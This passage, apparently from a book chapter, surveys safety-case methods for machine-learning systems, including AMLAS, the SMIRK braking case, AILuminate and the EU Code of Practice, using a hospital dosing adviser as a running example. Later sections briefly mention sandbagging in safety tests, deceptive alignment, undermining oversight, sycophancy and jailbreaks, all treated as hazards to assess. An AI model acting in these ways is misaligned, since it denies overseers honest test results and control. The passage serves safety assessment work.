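Researchers at the University of York developed a method for the safety case of a single learned component. They called it Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, or AMLAS. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out the first version, and Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, give an updated one. Kurd and Kelly's criteria of 2003 started from the desirable properties of a neural network, whereas AMLAS starts from the hazards of the system around it. The method has six stages:

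1. **Scoping:** Engineers take the safety requirements from the system's hazard analysis and decide which ones apply to the learned component.
2. **Requirements:** They translate these into measurable requirements on the model. Some concern its performance, and others concern its robustness when conditions vary.
3. **Data:** They specify what the data must contain, then check that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
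4. **Learning:** Developers train several candidate models, record the reason for each design decision and choose one model.
5. **Verification:** The chosen model undergoes tests on data that played no part in its development. This work has to be independent of the developers.
6. **Deployment:** Engineers install the model in the real system, repeat the tests there and plan how to monitor it.

Each stage has a ready-made argument pattern in GSN. The team fills in the details of its own system and joins the patterns to form the safety case. The team often has to return to earlier stages, for example when a failed test reveals a gap in the data.

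Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with the stop-sign detector that Hawkins also used to explain ISO/PAS 8800. The detector must find nearby signs in 95 percent of images. It must also meet two safety requirements that address other dangers. If the car stops for a sign that isn't there, another car may hit it from behind, so the chance of a false detection must be below 1 percent in each image. If the detector places a sign in the wrong position, the sign may seem to apply to the wrong road, so the detector must locate signs to within 1.2 metres.

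These figures make sense only in the context of the rest of the car. At ten images a second, a false detection rate of 1 percent would produce a false stop sign about every ten seconds. The software that decides when to brake must therefore wait until a sign has been detected in several images.

In the requirements stage, Paterson and colleagues replace all three figures with a single score, *mean average precision*, which must be at least 0.90. The score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how accurately it outlines each sign. Developers must show that a model with this score also meets the three original requirements, because the score alone does not guarantee it. For example, a detector that never reported a false sign but missed 8 percent of real ones could score about 0.92, which satisfies the 0.90 requirement but breaks the 95 percent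 limit.

The remaining stages of the example show what kind of evidence is involved. The images come from Germany, so the team removes signs that British roads do not have. Too few images show heavy rain, so it adds artificial ones. It then chooses the candidate model with the best balance between missed and false signs. Testers add more and more artificial fog until the score drops below 0.90, and compare that level with the fog the car is likely to drive through. Finally, the team repeats the tests on the car's own hardware, because the car's computer stores the model's weights less precisely than the developers' machines did.

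Applied to one hazard of the learned dosing adviser, the six stages might look like this:

| Stage | Overdose |
|---|---|
| Scoping | The adviser may recommend a dangerous overdose at most once in 5,000 recommendations |
| Requirements | The model must meet this limit for patients with poor kidney function as well as overall, and a tiny change in the kidney result must not cause a large jump in the dose |
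| Data | The training set includes enough patients with poor kidney function, and pharmacists have corrected any past overdoses |
| Learning | The developers choose the candidate with the fewest dangerous overdoses, even if another has a lower average error |
| Verification | An independent group tests the model on 15,000 new cases and finds no dangerous overdose |
| Deployment | The hospital repeats the tests with its live record system and watches for unfamiliar types of patient |

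The figure of 15,000 comes from the rule of three and covers only the overall limit. Another 15,000 cases from patients with poor kidney function would take 15 years to collect, so the safety case would have to rely partly on other safeguards.

AMLAS has been applied to the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Paterson and colleagues report that scoping and requirements were a significant challenge because sepsis and its treatment are complex and uncertain. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe and how the model could contribute to them.

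AMLAS leaves the adequacy claim to the safety case for the overall system. Its argument pattern for the scoping stage explicitly assumes that the system's safety process has identified the right requirements for the learned component. Hawkins and colleagues explain that the system-level safety case should support this assumption with a full argument and evidence. This division is reasonable, since the developers of a stop-sign detector can't analyse the hazards of the whole car. But it means that a component can have a complete AMLAS safety case even if nobody has written the system-level one. Paterson and colleagues say that developers need to combine AMLAS with guidance for the wider system, such as ISO 21448 for road vehicles.

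The assumption can also turn out to be wrong even after a careful analysis. When clinicians began using an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, they found hazardous conditions that the design team had not identified. In one, the tool correctly reported cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue on its map. The team had to reconsider its hazard analysis. The 2025 version of AMLAS does more to allow for such discoveries. Its deployment stage includes a log of assumptions about the equipment and inputs, along with checks for wider changes that could make the safety requirements unsuitable.

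AMLAS suits models that are trained on labelled examples and not updated afterwards. Generative models, such as large language models, are outside its main scope, and their developers are working on other kinds of safety case. Paterson and colleagues list open questions, including how to choose precise measures for the requirements and how to justify the data criteria on safety grounds.

### Adelard's templates

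Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) at Adelard, a British safety consultancy, published argument templates for autonomous systems at about the same time as the first version of AMLAS. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory paid for the work. The templates cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a learned sensor and changes to the system over time.

Hazard analysis has its own template, which is the most important difference from AMLAS for anyone with a hazard list. Its claims include that the analysis used suitable criteria for judging risk, an appropriate process, and qualified and experienced people, and that it identified all relevant scenarios and all potential controls. A team that uses the template therefore has to provide evidence for much of what AMLAS assumes.

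The templates use a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence instead of GSN. In this notation, a *side claim* justifies a step in the argument. Suppose the dosing team replaces the claim "the adviser is acceptably safe" with "the adviser meets its four safety requirements". This step is valid only if meeting the requirements would make the adviser acceptably safe. The side claim is therefore that the requirements are well defined, complete and valid. Their completeness depends on the hazard list, so a reviewer can see where the argument relies on the list.

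Bloomfield and colleagues also ask teams to write down *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim might fail. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false. If the claim is that overdoses are rare, a rebutting defeater might be that the adviser recommended three during last week's trial. An undercutting defeater is only a reason to doubt the claim. For example, testers may have compared the adviser's doses with past prescriptions, some of which were overdoses themselves. The team then adds claims or evidence to answer each defeater. One doubt that Bloomfield and colleagues list is that a case has not dealt with certain hazards.

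They also suggest looking for doubts by writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. This could work well for a hazard list. If the hospital asks two pharmacists to argue that the adviser is dangerous, they have no reason to limit themselves to the four hazards the team already knows about. It is harder to say how much confidence remains once the team has answered the defeaters. Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating that confidence as a research topic and expect that teams will often just judge that the doubts are no longer significant.

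The safety monitor template has environmental, health and behaviour guards, along with recovery actions. In the dosing system, the environmental guard could reject a 14-year-old patient, the health guard could detect that the link to the laboratory has failed, and the behaviour guard could block a dose above the maximum.

Paterson and colleagues criticise the templates for not explaining how to connect the safety argument to the work of developing a model. The criticism is fair, but AMLAS can fill that gap. The dosing team could use Adelard's templates for the system, including its hazard analysis, and AMLAS for the branch of the argument about the model.

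### SMIRK, from hazard to evidence

Few companies publish their safety cases, so outsiders can rarely trace a hazard through to the test results. Borg and colleagues, however, have published the software, data and safety case for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. They believe theirs is the first complete application of AMLAS by people who did not develop it.

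When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, SMIRK passes a camera image to a neural network that detects pedestrians. If the network finds one, a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. This *familiarity check* compresses and then reconstructs that part of the image, which works badly for unfamiliar objects. The car brakes if the object passes this check and satisfies a few simple rules, such as that pedestrians must be on the ground.

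The operating context is very narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Borg and colleagues held a hazard workshop with people from every organisation in the project, and identified two types of hazard:

| | Missed pedestrian | Ghost braking |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | The car fails to brake for a pedestrian | The car brakes when it should not |
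| Severity | Very high | High, and possibly fatal |
| Can the driver prevent harm? | Usually, by braking | Hardly ever |
| Requirement on the learned component | Identify pedestrians whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds | Reject objects that do not resemble the training data |

The team then set numerical limits. Testers who had taken no part in developing the network checked them on 208,884 new images, first without the familiarity check and then with it:

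| Measure | Limit | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses within 80 metres | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The system also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, and its largest error was 12.8 centimetres. It had to process ten images a second, which allows 100 milliseconds for each, and the slowest took 51.6 milliseconds.

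The last row of the table shows that SMIRK fails one of its written requirements, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it meets them all. The requirement is that 99 percent of five-image sequences contain no more than one miss, so at most 1 percent may contain two or more. SMIRK's 2.3 percent exceeds that limit and passes only under the 3 percent limit used in the published results.

The familiarity check also makes one hazard less likely and the other more likely. It reduces false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but increases misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Nearly all the additional misses involve one of the three simulated people in these images, a male construction worker. The training images included no construction workers, so the check probably rejects him as unfamiliar.

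Each of the three people appears in about a third of the images, so the published counts imply that SMIRK misses the construction worker in roughly 8 percent of images within 50 metres, which is above the 7 percent limit. The overall rate of 3.2 percent does not show this, just as an overall score can miss overdoses in patients with poor kidney function. Borg and colleagues did check the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, and SMIRK met those limits. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, so a single mistake could prevent the car from braking for a road worker at all.

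The team also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian, including the construction worker in four scenarios, and for none of the shapes. Repeating the scenarios with slightly different speeds and distances gave the same results. This is encouraging, but 26 tests with shapes are too few to show that ghost braking is rare. Even if they were a random sample of real driving, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 11 percent on the rate of ghost braking.

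The car still hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 scenarios. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second. SMIRK braked as soon as it could, and the car hit the pedestrian at 15.99 metres per second. The test required only that the car start to brake, so this counts as a pass. Neither listed hazard occurred, because SMIRK neither missed the pedestrian nor braked without reason. Both entries describe ways the braking system can go wrong, so they are failure modes in the terminology used here. A hazard such as "the car is about to hit a pedestrian" would have included this case and might have led the team to consider a lower speed limit.

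Another weakness is where the limits came from. Borg and colleagues took the 93 percent figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked that it was workable for SMIRK. In the stop-sign example, engineers start from an acceptable number of missed signs. Without a similar calculation, nobody can say how many collisions a 93 percent detection rate would allow.

Borg and colleagues are open about many of the limitations:

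- They have not analysed systematically how the safety case would apply to a real car, and they warn that nobody should use SMIRK in one.
- Nothing appears in the simulator unless a script puts it there, so SMIRK has met very few objects that are not pedestrians.
- All the simulated people have the same radar signature, and more realistic signatures might have changed the results.
- The familiarity check is unreliable for objects closer than 10 metres, so the team turned it off at that range.
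- The network is less accurate when the edge of the image cuts off part of a pedestrian, and the design does not cover people who are sitting or lying on the road.

Like other AMLAS cases, SMIRK's assumes that somebody has defined the safety requirements correctly. The hazard workshop supports this assumption. Borg and colleagues removed most of the information about what each partner contributed, because companies feared legal liability. This is understandable, but it leaves less evidence for the adequacy claim, since a reviewer can't judge whether the right people were involved. The later review is better documented. Reviewers found that two requirements were missing, one about pedestrians' size and the other about their appearance.

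### Assuring the system around the AI

SMIRK needed 34 separate items of documentation and evidence for one component on an almost empty road. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, think developers can often avoid this work. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, their paper for the ESREL conference on safety and reliability, distinguishes between making an AI safe and using it safely. They argue that testing alone can't provide enough assurance for a safety-critical AI, and that other methods restrict what the AI can do or learn. Developers who insist on a safe AI may therefore end up with a less capable one.

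The alternative is to rely on conventional equipment for safety. Many industrial plants already have an independent safety function, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Engineers can add an AI controller and keep the old controller as a backup. A monitor checks the plant many times a minute or faster and selects which controller to use. If the AI controls the plant poorly, the old controller takes over, and if that is not enough, the safety function shuts the plant down. A poor AI may cause unnecessary shutdowns, which are a reliability problem rather than a safety problem. The safety case mainly has to show that the AI and the monitor cannot interfere with the safety function. The AI can continue to learn during use because the argument does not depend on how it works.

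Some systems have no independent safety function. The monitor and the old controller must then keep the system safe between them, and Winther and Fredriksen say that the safety case needs to support three claims:

1. The monitor detects that the system is leaving its defined limits, and hands over control before the system becomes unsafe.
2. The old controller can keep the system safe from that point on.
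3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can cause the old controller to fail.

For the dosing adviser, the monitor could be a program that checks every recommendation before the clinician sees it, and the backup could be a dosing table written by pharmacists. The team would have to show that the program catches dangerous recommendations, that the table gives safe doses for the patients concerned, and that a fault in the adviser cannot alter the table. This approach still needs the adequacy claim, because the program checks only the limits it is given. If allergy is not on the hazard list, the program will not check for allergies.

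According to Winther and Fredriksen, the main question for a system without an independent safety function is how quickly it can become unsafe. A chemical process that heats up over several minutes leaves time to change controllers, but a faster one may not. They also accept that AI is sometimes the only realistic option, as in autonomous driving. In that case, they say, developers are "stuck" if they cannot provide enough assurance for it.

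The approach also fails when no simpler safeguard can recognise the hazard. Winther and Fredriksen suggest that a car can avoid collisions with radar or laser sensors and simple rules. Such a car could protect pedestrians without AI by braking for anything solid in its path. But it would also brake for traffic cones and cardboard boxes, which SMIRK's developers count as ghost braking. A simple safeguard could therefore prevent one of SMIRK's hazards only by making the other more common. To control both, the car has to tell a person from a cone, which is why SMIRK uses a neural network.

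Simple safeguards therefore work best when the system has a state that is always safe. A railway can set its signals to "stop" whenever something is wrong. A hospital cannot simply withhold an antibiotic whenever the adviser's recommendation looks doubtful, because the patient may die of the infection. For each of the four hazards, there is a fairly simple safeguard that deals with many cases but not all:

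| Hazard | Simple safeguard | A case it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Overdose | A table of maximum doses that takes kidney function into account | The record contains an old weight |
| Undertreatment | A table of the lowest effective doses | The dose is above the minimum but too low for this patient's severe infection |
| Interaction | A national list of interactions | A new drug is not yet on the list |
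| Allergy | A comparison with the recorded allergies | Nobody has recorded the allergy |

A better model would probably not help with the old weight, the new drug or the unrecorded allergy, because the necessary information is missing. The hospital would do more good by weighing patients regularly, updating the interaction list and asking patients about their allergies. For the severe infection, however, the record may contain everything needed to choose the right dose. A simple table cannot make that judgement, and the hospital bought the adviser to help with it. For this part of undertreatment, the safety case needs evidence about the model itself, of the kind AMLAS describes.

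## Hazard lists for general-purpose AI models

Suppose the hospital replaces the dosing adviser with a large language model. Such a model learns from a vast amount of text and can answer questions on almost any subject. It will suggest a dose when a clinician asks for one, but it will also translate a letter, write a program or explain a tax form, and the company that built it never listed these uses. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) defines a general-purpose model as one that developers create without explicitly considering the system it will become part of.

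The developer of a general-purpose model can't follow the procedure that produced the dosing team's hazard list. SHARD analysts need information flows between known components, and STPA analysts need a controller and something for it to control. The hospital has all of these, but the developer has only a model, with no patients who could receive an overdose. The developer could analyse the most likely uses one by one, but customers keep finding new uses after release.

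Developers therefore start from what they don't want the model to do, or make possible, in any setting:

| Starting point | Example | What the developer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted content | An answer encourages self-harm | Who will read it |
| Dangerous capability | The model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon | Whether anyone who wants to do this has the materials |
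| Unwanted behaviour | The model performs worse in safety tests than elsewhere | What job the model will have after the tests |

Habli and colleagues compare dangerous capabilities to common cause failures, in which one event disables several parts of a system at once, as when a flood stops both a pump and its backup. Hacking ability is likewise a concern whether the model is used by a hospital or a bank. They also complain that authors seldom define "capability", and adopt the International AI Safety Report's definition of it as the range of tasks a system can perform and how well it performs them.

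The first of the three examples is a failure mode and the other two are possible causes, so none of them is a hazard in the sense used so far. Somebody still has to connect them to a situation in which a person is in danger.

### AILuminate's twelve categories

MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and academics, runs a benchmark called AILuminate that tests how chatbots respond to dangerous or otherwise undesirable requests. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe its first full version. A working group chose the hazard categories by consensus. Anyone could join, but most members were researchers and engineers. MLCommons still uses the same twelve categories:

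| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
| Non-physical | Non-violent crimes; intellectual property; defamation; hate; privacy |
| Contextual | Specialised advice; sexual content |

Contextual hazards are harmful only in some applications, so a company can leave them out of its assessment. Each category has a rule that separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. For example, a chatbot may describe a violent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse one. It may still write a story in which a character encourages a bank robbery.

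The official test has 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each category. Some imitate malicious or vulnerable users who ask directly, and others imitate users who know a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. None imitate an expert who keeps adapting the attack. Several language models jointly assess whether each answer breaks a rule, and people check a small sample.

The chatbot then receives a grade from "poor" to "excellent". A "good" chatbot gives between half and one and a half times as many unacceptable answers as a reference system. "Excellent" requires fewer than 0.1 percent unacceptable answers, so a chatbot could give 11 unacceptable answers out of 12,000 and still qualify. If all 11 were about suicide and self-harm, its rate in that category would be 1.1 percent. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each category, which would help a careful reader notice such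 a concentration.

Dosing questions come under specialised advice, along with legal, financial and electoral matters. In this category, raters check whether an answer contains advice and whether it carries a disclaimer. The guidance tells them not to consider accuracy:

| Answer to a question about a dose | Result |
|---|---|
| Ten times the safe dose, with a suggestion to consult a pharmacist | Acceptable |
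| The right dose, without a disclaimer | Unacceptable |

A rule about disclaimers is presumably much easier to apply to thousands of answers than a check of their medical content. It may also suit members of the public, who might follow the advice to consult a professional and call a pharmacist. On a ward, the clinician is already the appropriate professional and will soon stop noticing a disclaimer that appears under every answer. The hospital therefore can't use a good grade in this category as evidence about overdose.

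Ghosh and colleagues write that the MLCommons taxonomy "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm". It covers only the content of a single answer to a single prompt, so it excludes dangers that build up over a long conversation. MLCommons also leaves out bias, because testers would need repeated interactions to detect it.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere collected existing categories, whereas the AILuminate group wrote its own. In an account of the collection's first version from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, project leader Peter Slattery worried that decision-makers who relied on incomplete overviews would develop "collective blind spots". His team retrieved more than 17,000 records, identified 43 existing classifications of AI risk and extracted over 700 risks from them.

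The repository has since more than doubled, to 1,725 risks from 74 sources (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, *The AI risk repository*, 2026). MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) added nine frameworks, including one that classifies failures of generative AI from 499 publicly reported incidents.

They classify each risk twice. The domain taxonomy sorts risks by subject, into seven domains with 24 subdomains. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines all of them:

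| Domain | Subdomains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | Unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | 2 | Attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | 2 | False or misleading information |
| Malicious actors | 3 | Fraud and scams |
| Human–computer interaction | 2 | Overreliance and unsafe use |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 6 | Governance failure |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | Lack of capability or robustness |

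Suppose the language model recommends too high a drug dose for a patient with poor kidney function, and a clinician who has come to trust the model confirms the dose. This case could be classified under false information, overreliance or lack of robustness, and also under unequal performance if the model does worse for such patients in general. The subdomains overlap because some describe causes, some describe failure modes and others, such as environmental harm, describe the harm itself.

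The repository contains 1,725 descriptions of risks, but the number of separate risks is probably smaller. Slattery and colleagues point out that different words often describe the same concern, and that the same word can describe different problems. A risk that appears in 30 frameworks may be one that authors often write about, without being common or severe.

The causal taxonomy asks who or what causes a risk (a human or an AI), whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. Each question also has an "other" category. Leaving that aside, there are eight combinations, and a hazard team could use them much like guide words. Four of them might produce these entries for the hospital's language model:

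| Source | Intent | Timing | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Unintentional | Before deployment | The hospital copies an old dosing guide into the model's instructions |
| Human | Intentional | After deployment | Somebody poses as a clinician to find out how much of a drug to misuse |
| AI | Unintentional | After deployment | The model confuses two drugs with similar names |
| AI | Intentional | Before deployment | The model underperforms in a test in a way that helps it avoid restrictions |

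A dosing team would be unlikely to think of the last entry, and no SHARD guide word would lead to it. A collection drawn from 74 sources is useful for finding hazards like this, but the team would still have to judge whether the entry matters on the ward.

### The four systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it after consulting developers, researchers and civil society groups. The chapter on safety and security concerns models with *systemic risk*, meaning the most capable ones, whose effects could spread widely through society. It specifies four risks that every signatory must assess:

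| Specified risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | The model makes an attack or accident with such materials much easier, or its effects much worse |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model |
| Cyber offence | The model makes large, sophisticated cyberattacks possible, for example on critical infrastructure |
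| Harmful manipulation | The model makes it possible to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers |

Loss of control comes closest to a hazard in the strict sense, because it is a state of affairs. The other three describe what somebody could do with the model.

The Code also requires signatories to look beyond these four for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and to develop scenarios for the risks they identify. This process resembles a hazard analysis more closely than either of the other lists does. An overdose on one ward would still be too small to count as a systemic risk, but a widely used model that gave thousands of hospitals the same wrong dose might count.

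The three lists also differ in legal weight. The AILuminate test is voluntary, and the MIT repository is only a reference work. Signing the EU Code is also voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. But the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce such risks, whether or not it has signed the Code. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act.

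| List | What it classifies | Current size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Chatbots' answers | 12 categories | Voluntary |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Risks that other authors have described | 1,725 risks in 24 subdomains | Voluntary |
| EU Code of Practice | Risks to society from the most capable models | 4 specified risks, plus any others the developer finds | Voluntary to sign, but tied to a binding law |

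### Where the lists enter a safety case

The BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded") gives both kinds of list a place. Habli and colleagues work at the University of York, and several of them developed AMLAS, the method for learned components. They divide the safety case for an AI system into four connected arguments. If the hospital adapted a general-purpose model for dosing, they might look like this:

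| Argument | Main question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Do the people affected share the benefits and risks fairly? | Patients with poor kidney function don't bear most of the risk for everyone else's benefit |
| System | Is the system safe enough, both inside its operating context and outside it? | The ward controls overdose, undertreatment, interaction and allergy |
| Purpose-specific model | Does the adapted model meet the safety requirements from the system argument? | Tests show how often it recommends a dangerous dose |
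| General-purpose model | Could the model's capabilities cause unacceptable outcomes? | The developer tests whether it can help with weapons or cyberattacks |

The dosing team's hazard list serves as context in the system argument. Habli and colleagues attach a marker to it that points to a separate argument for confidence in the list, covering how the team generated, reviewed and updated the scenarios. The developer's list belongs in the last argument, whose top claim is that the model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes. For each capability, the developer must show either that it cannot cause such an outcome or that controls reduce the risk.

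This pattern adapts an earlier scheme by Clymer and colleagues for advanced AI. Habli and colleagues insist that the developer define "unacceptable outcomes", because that definition determines which hazards go on the list. If the developer defines them as events that kill thousands of people, the list may omit a capability that could kill one patient at a time.

One of their examples shows what a developer would miss without the system argument. Researchers had trained a model by trial and error to recommend vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Abrupt changes in dose can make a patient's blood pressure collapse or soar. The researchers counted how often consecutive doses differed by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute:

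| Source of the doses | Large changes, out of 2,160 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 | 3% |
| Original model | 756 | 35% |
| Retrained model | 170 | 8% |

The researchers retrained the model with information about the change from the previous dose and a penalty for large changes. It then made sudden changes in vasopressor dose much less often, but still almost three times as often as clinicians. No general hazard list includes such changes. The researchers could look for them only because they knew what the drug does to patients.

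Habli and colleagues give a structure and examples for the BIG argument, but do not present a complete safety case for any one system. They say that arguments for the most capable general-purpose models, often called *frontier* models, are at an early stage and have not yet had independent scrutiny.

### Arguing that the model can't do it

The simplest way to deal with an entry on a capability list is an *inability argument*, which claims that the model isn't capable enough to cause the outcome. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, mention one about cyberattacks from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. For the claim that a model can't help a novice shut down a hospital's computers, the argument might go like this:

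1. The developer describes the outcome, which here is an attack that makes patient records unavailable for days.
2. Security experts work out what help the novice would need, such as finding a weakness in the network and writing software to exploit it.
3. They design test tasks that are easier than the real attack, so that a model that fails them would probably fail at the attack too.
4. Testers try hard to make the model succeed. They give it suitable tools, many attempts and perhaps extra training.
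5. The model fails the tasks, and the developer concludes that it can't provide the help.

If a general-purpose model can't do something harmful, its developer can rule out that hazard without knowing who the customers are or how well any safeguards work.

A failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one. A single success proves that the model can do the task, while a failure may only mean that the testers used the wrong tools or instructions. A small number of attempts can also miss a capability. If a model fails 50 independent attempts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 6 percent on its success rate. If the true rate were 6 percent, someone who tried 100 times would almost certainly succeed at least once.

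These weaknesses matter little for a model that is far from succeeding. As models improve, they begin to pass the easier tasks, which removes the evidence that they can't carry out the attack but doesn't show that they can. The developer then needs harder tasks that more closely resemble a real attack, and the margin for error shrinks each time. Users can also improve a model after release by connecting it to better tools, so the version the developer tested may be less capable than the one in use. Even a long series of failures proves little if the model can recognise a test and underperform.

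Anthropic reached this point with biological and similar weapons in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model could give novices substantial help with such weapons, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models, so it applied stricter safeguards as a precaution. Its safety argument now depended on the safeguards working rather than on the model being incapable, and so needed different evidence. That evidence can be unfavourable. Habli and colleagues cite tests of an earlier Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which the British and American government institutes found that *jailbreaks* (prompts written to get round safeguards) could make it assist with potentially harmful requests.

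A model's inability to do something lasts longer when it comes from the system's design than from the model's lack of skill. If the hospital's model has no connection to the ordering system, it can't place an order itself, and neither can a more capable version with the same connections. The hospital can check this by inspecting the connections. The developer can't make the same argument about the model in general, because another customer may connect it to anything.

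### Capability thresholds

Developers need to decide in advance when an inability argument will no longer suffice, and several use capability thresholds for this. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model may pose severe risks. In the version that Habli and colleagues examined in 2025, these levels almost exclusively concerned deliberate misuse and *deceptive alignment*, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also tied stronger safeguards to greater capabilities and used safety cases to justify them.

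Feakins and colleagues compare these capability thresholds to safety integrity levels, the reliability grades for conventional safety functions. Both link a level of danger to a level of protection. Integrity levels usually come from industry standards, while developers set their own capability thresholds under voluntary commitments. Integrity levels also limit how often a safety function may fail, whereas a capability threshold by itself sets only the point at which safeguards become necessary. They suggest developing industry standards for the hazards behind each threshold, but acknowledge that safety engineers have long had reservations about integrity levels.

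Even a capability threshold includes assumptions about the world. Habli and colleagues discuss a threshold that Google DeepMind suggested for models that significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats. For harm to occur, the non-expert must also have hostile intentions and the resources to act on the knowledge. They conclude that the model alone can't produce the harm, and that developers should separate their claims about the model from their assumptions about society.

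### Can a fixed list replace hazard analysis?

Feakins and colleagues presented their paper at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They argue that developers have borrowed the term "safety case" without much of the engineering behind it. In established industries, a team first describes the system and its setting, then identifies the hazards. For frontier models, they say, it is still unclear which hazardous events developers should identify, or who should decide. (Habli is an author of both this paper and the BIG argument, so the two are not independent criticisms.)

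They also worry about what the existing lists leave out. Clymer and colleagues defined a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, may never cause harm on that scale, but it could still amplify bias or cause psychological harm. On a hospital ward, it could cause an overdose if a doctor typed "500 milligrams is right for her, isn't it?" and the model agreed even though the dose was too high.

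Feakins and colleagues unintentionally show how the two kinds of list can conflict. In their example about CBRN weapons, the developer reduces the danger partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which rewards the model for answers people prefer. This training can make the model more sycophantic, a risk the developer in the example may choose to accept. A developer with only a capability list might consider this a good trade-off. The hospital would want to know about the increased risk of sycophancy before letting doctors ask the model leading questions, and should list sycophancy in its hazard log as a cause of overdose.

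Another objection is that many frontier safety cases begin after developers have built the model, when tests are supposed to show that it has no dangerous capabilities. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which engineers consider safe because of decisions they made throughout the design. Tests are only one part of that argument. For AI models, Feakins and colleagues want evidence from the model's whole life, including how developers filtered the training data, and a hazard log that assigns someone to each unacceptable hazard.

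OpenAI moved toward earlier safety cases in September 2026, when it stated that they should precede further frontier training runs. An earlier safety case could influence choices that are hard to reverse later, such as what data to use. But it would have to rely on forecasts and evidence from previous models, because the new model would not exist yet. It would also be further from any particular use, so it would not answer the complaint about missing context.

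The case for starting from capabilities is that developers have to decide whether to release a model before they know what customers will do with it, and some of the possible harms are too large to discover through experience. Habli and colleagues accept much of this. They agree that some capabilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests or undermining human oversight, are a concern wherever a model is used. They argue that developers should establish with high confidence that a model does not behave in these ways, but should not call it safe or unsafe on that basis. The safety assessment can follow once somebody knows where the model will be used.

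Feakins and colleagues' own example of a safety case also has the problem of fixed lists. The example, in Goal Structuring Notation, lists two hazardous events, "CBRN-relevant output" and "deceptive alignment", followed by "etc". Both entries come from the existing debate about frontier AI rather than from analysis of a particular system. The diagram marks the list as needing an argument for its completeness, and it divides the controls for each event into development, deployment and later use. These are improvements, but the example leaves the hardest part, identifying the other hazardous events, undone.

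A hospital that uses a general-purpose model needs both a list of the model's dangerous capabilities and a list of the hazards in its own use of the model. It has to rely on the developer for the capability list, since it can't test whether the model would help somebody make a nerve agent. But the hospital has to identify local hazards itself, such as a ward that stores patients' weights in pounds, because the developer can't know about them. The distinction matters most when a developer's safety case, or a good benchmark score, leads a customer to believe that it doesn't need its own hazard analysis.

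Both organisations will also overlook some uses unless they deliberately analyse them. Suppose the hospital decides against a language model, but a nurse asks a public chatbot on her own phone how fast to run an infusion. The hospital has no deployment to assess, and the developer is not working with a particular ward. Under AILuminate's rules, the chatbot's answer is acceptable as long as it tells her to check with a professional.

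## Old and new taxonomies applied to the same cases

A public chatbot that recommends the wrong dose can pass AILuminate's rules, yet Fox and Thomson would put the same product at the most serious of their four risk levels. The two results are compatible, because AILuminate classifies answers and the levels classify whole applications. Applying several taxonomies to the same events shows which of them conflict and which a team can use together. Four events involving the dosing adviser will serve:

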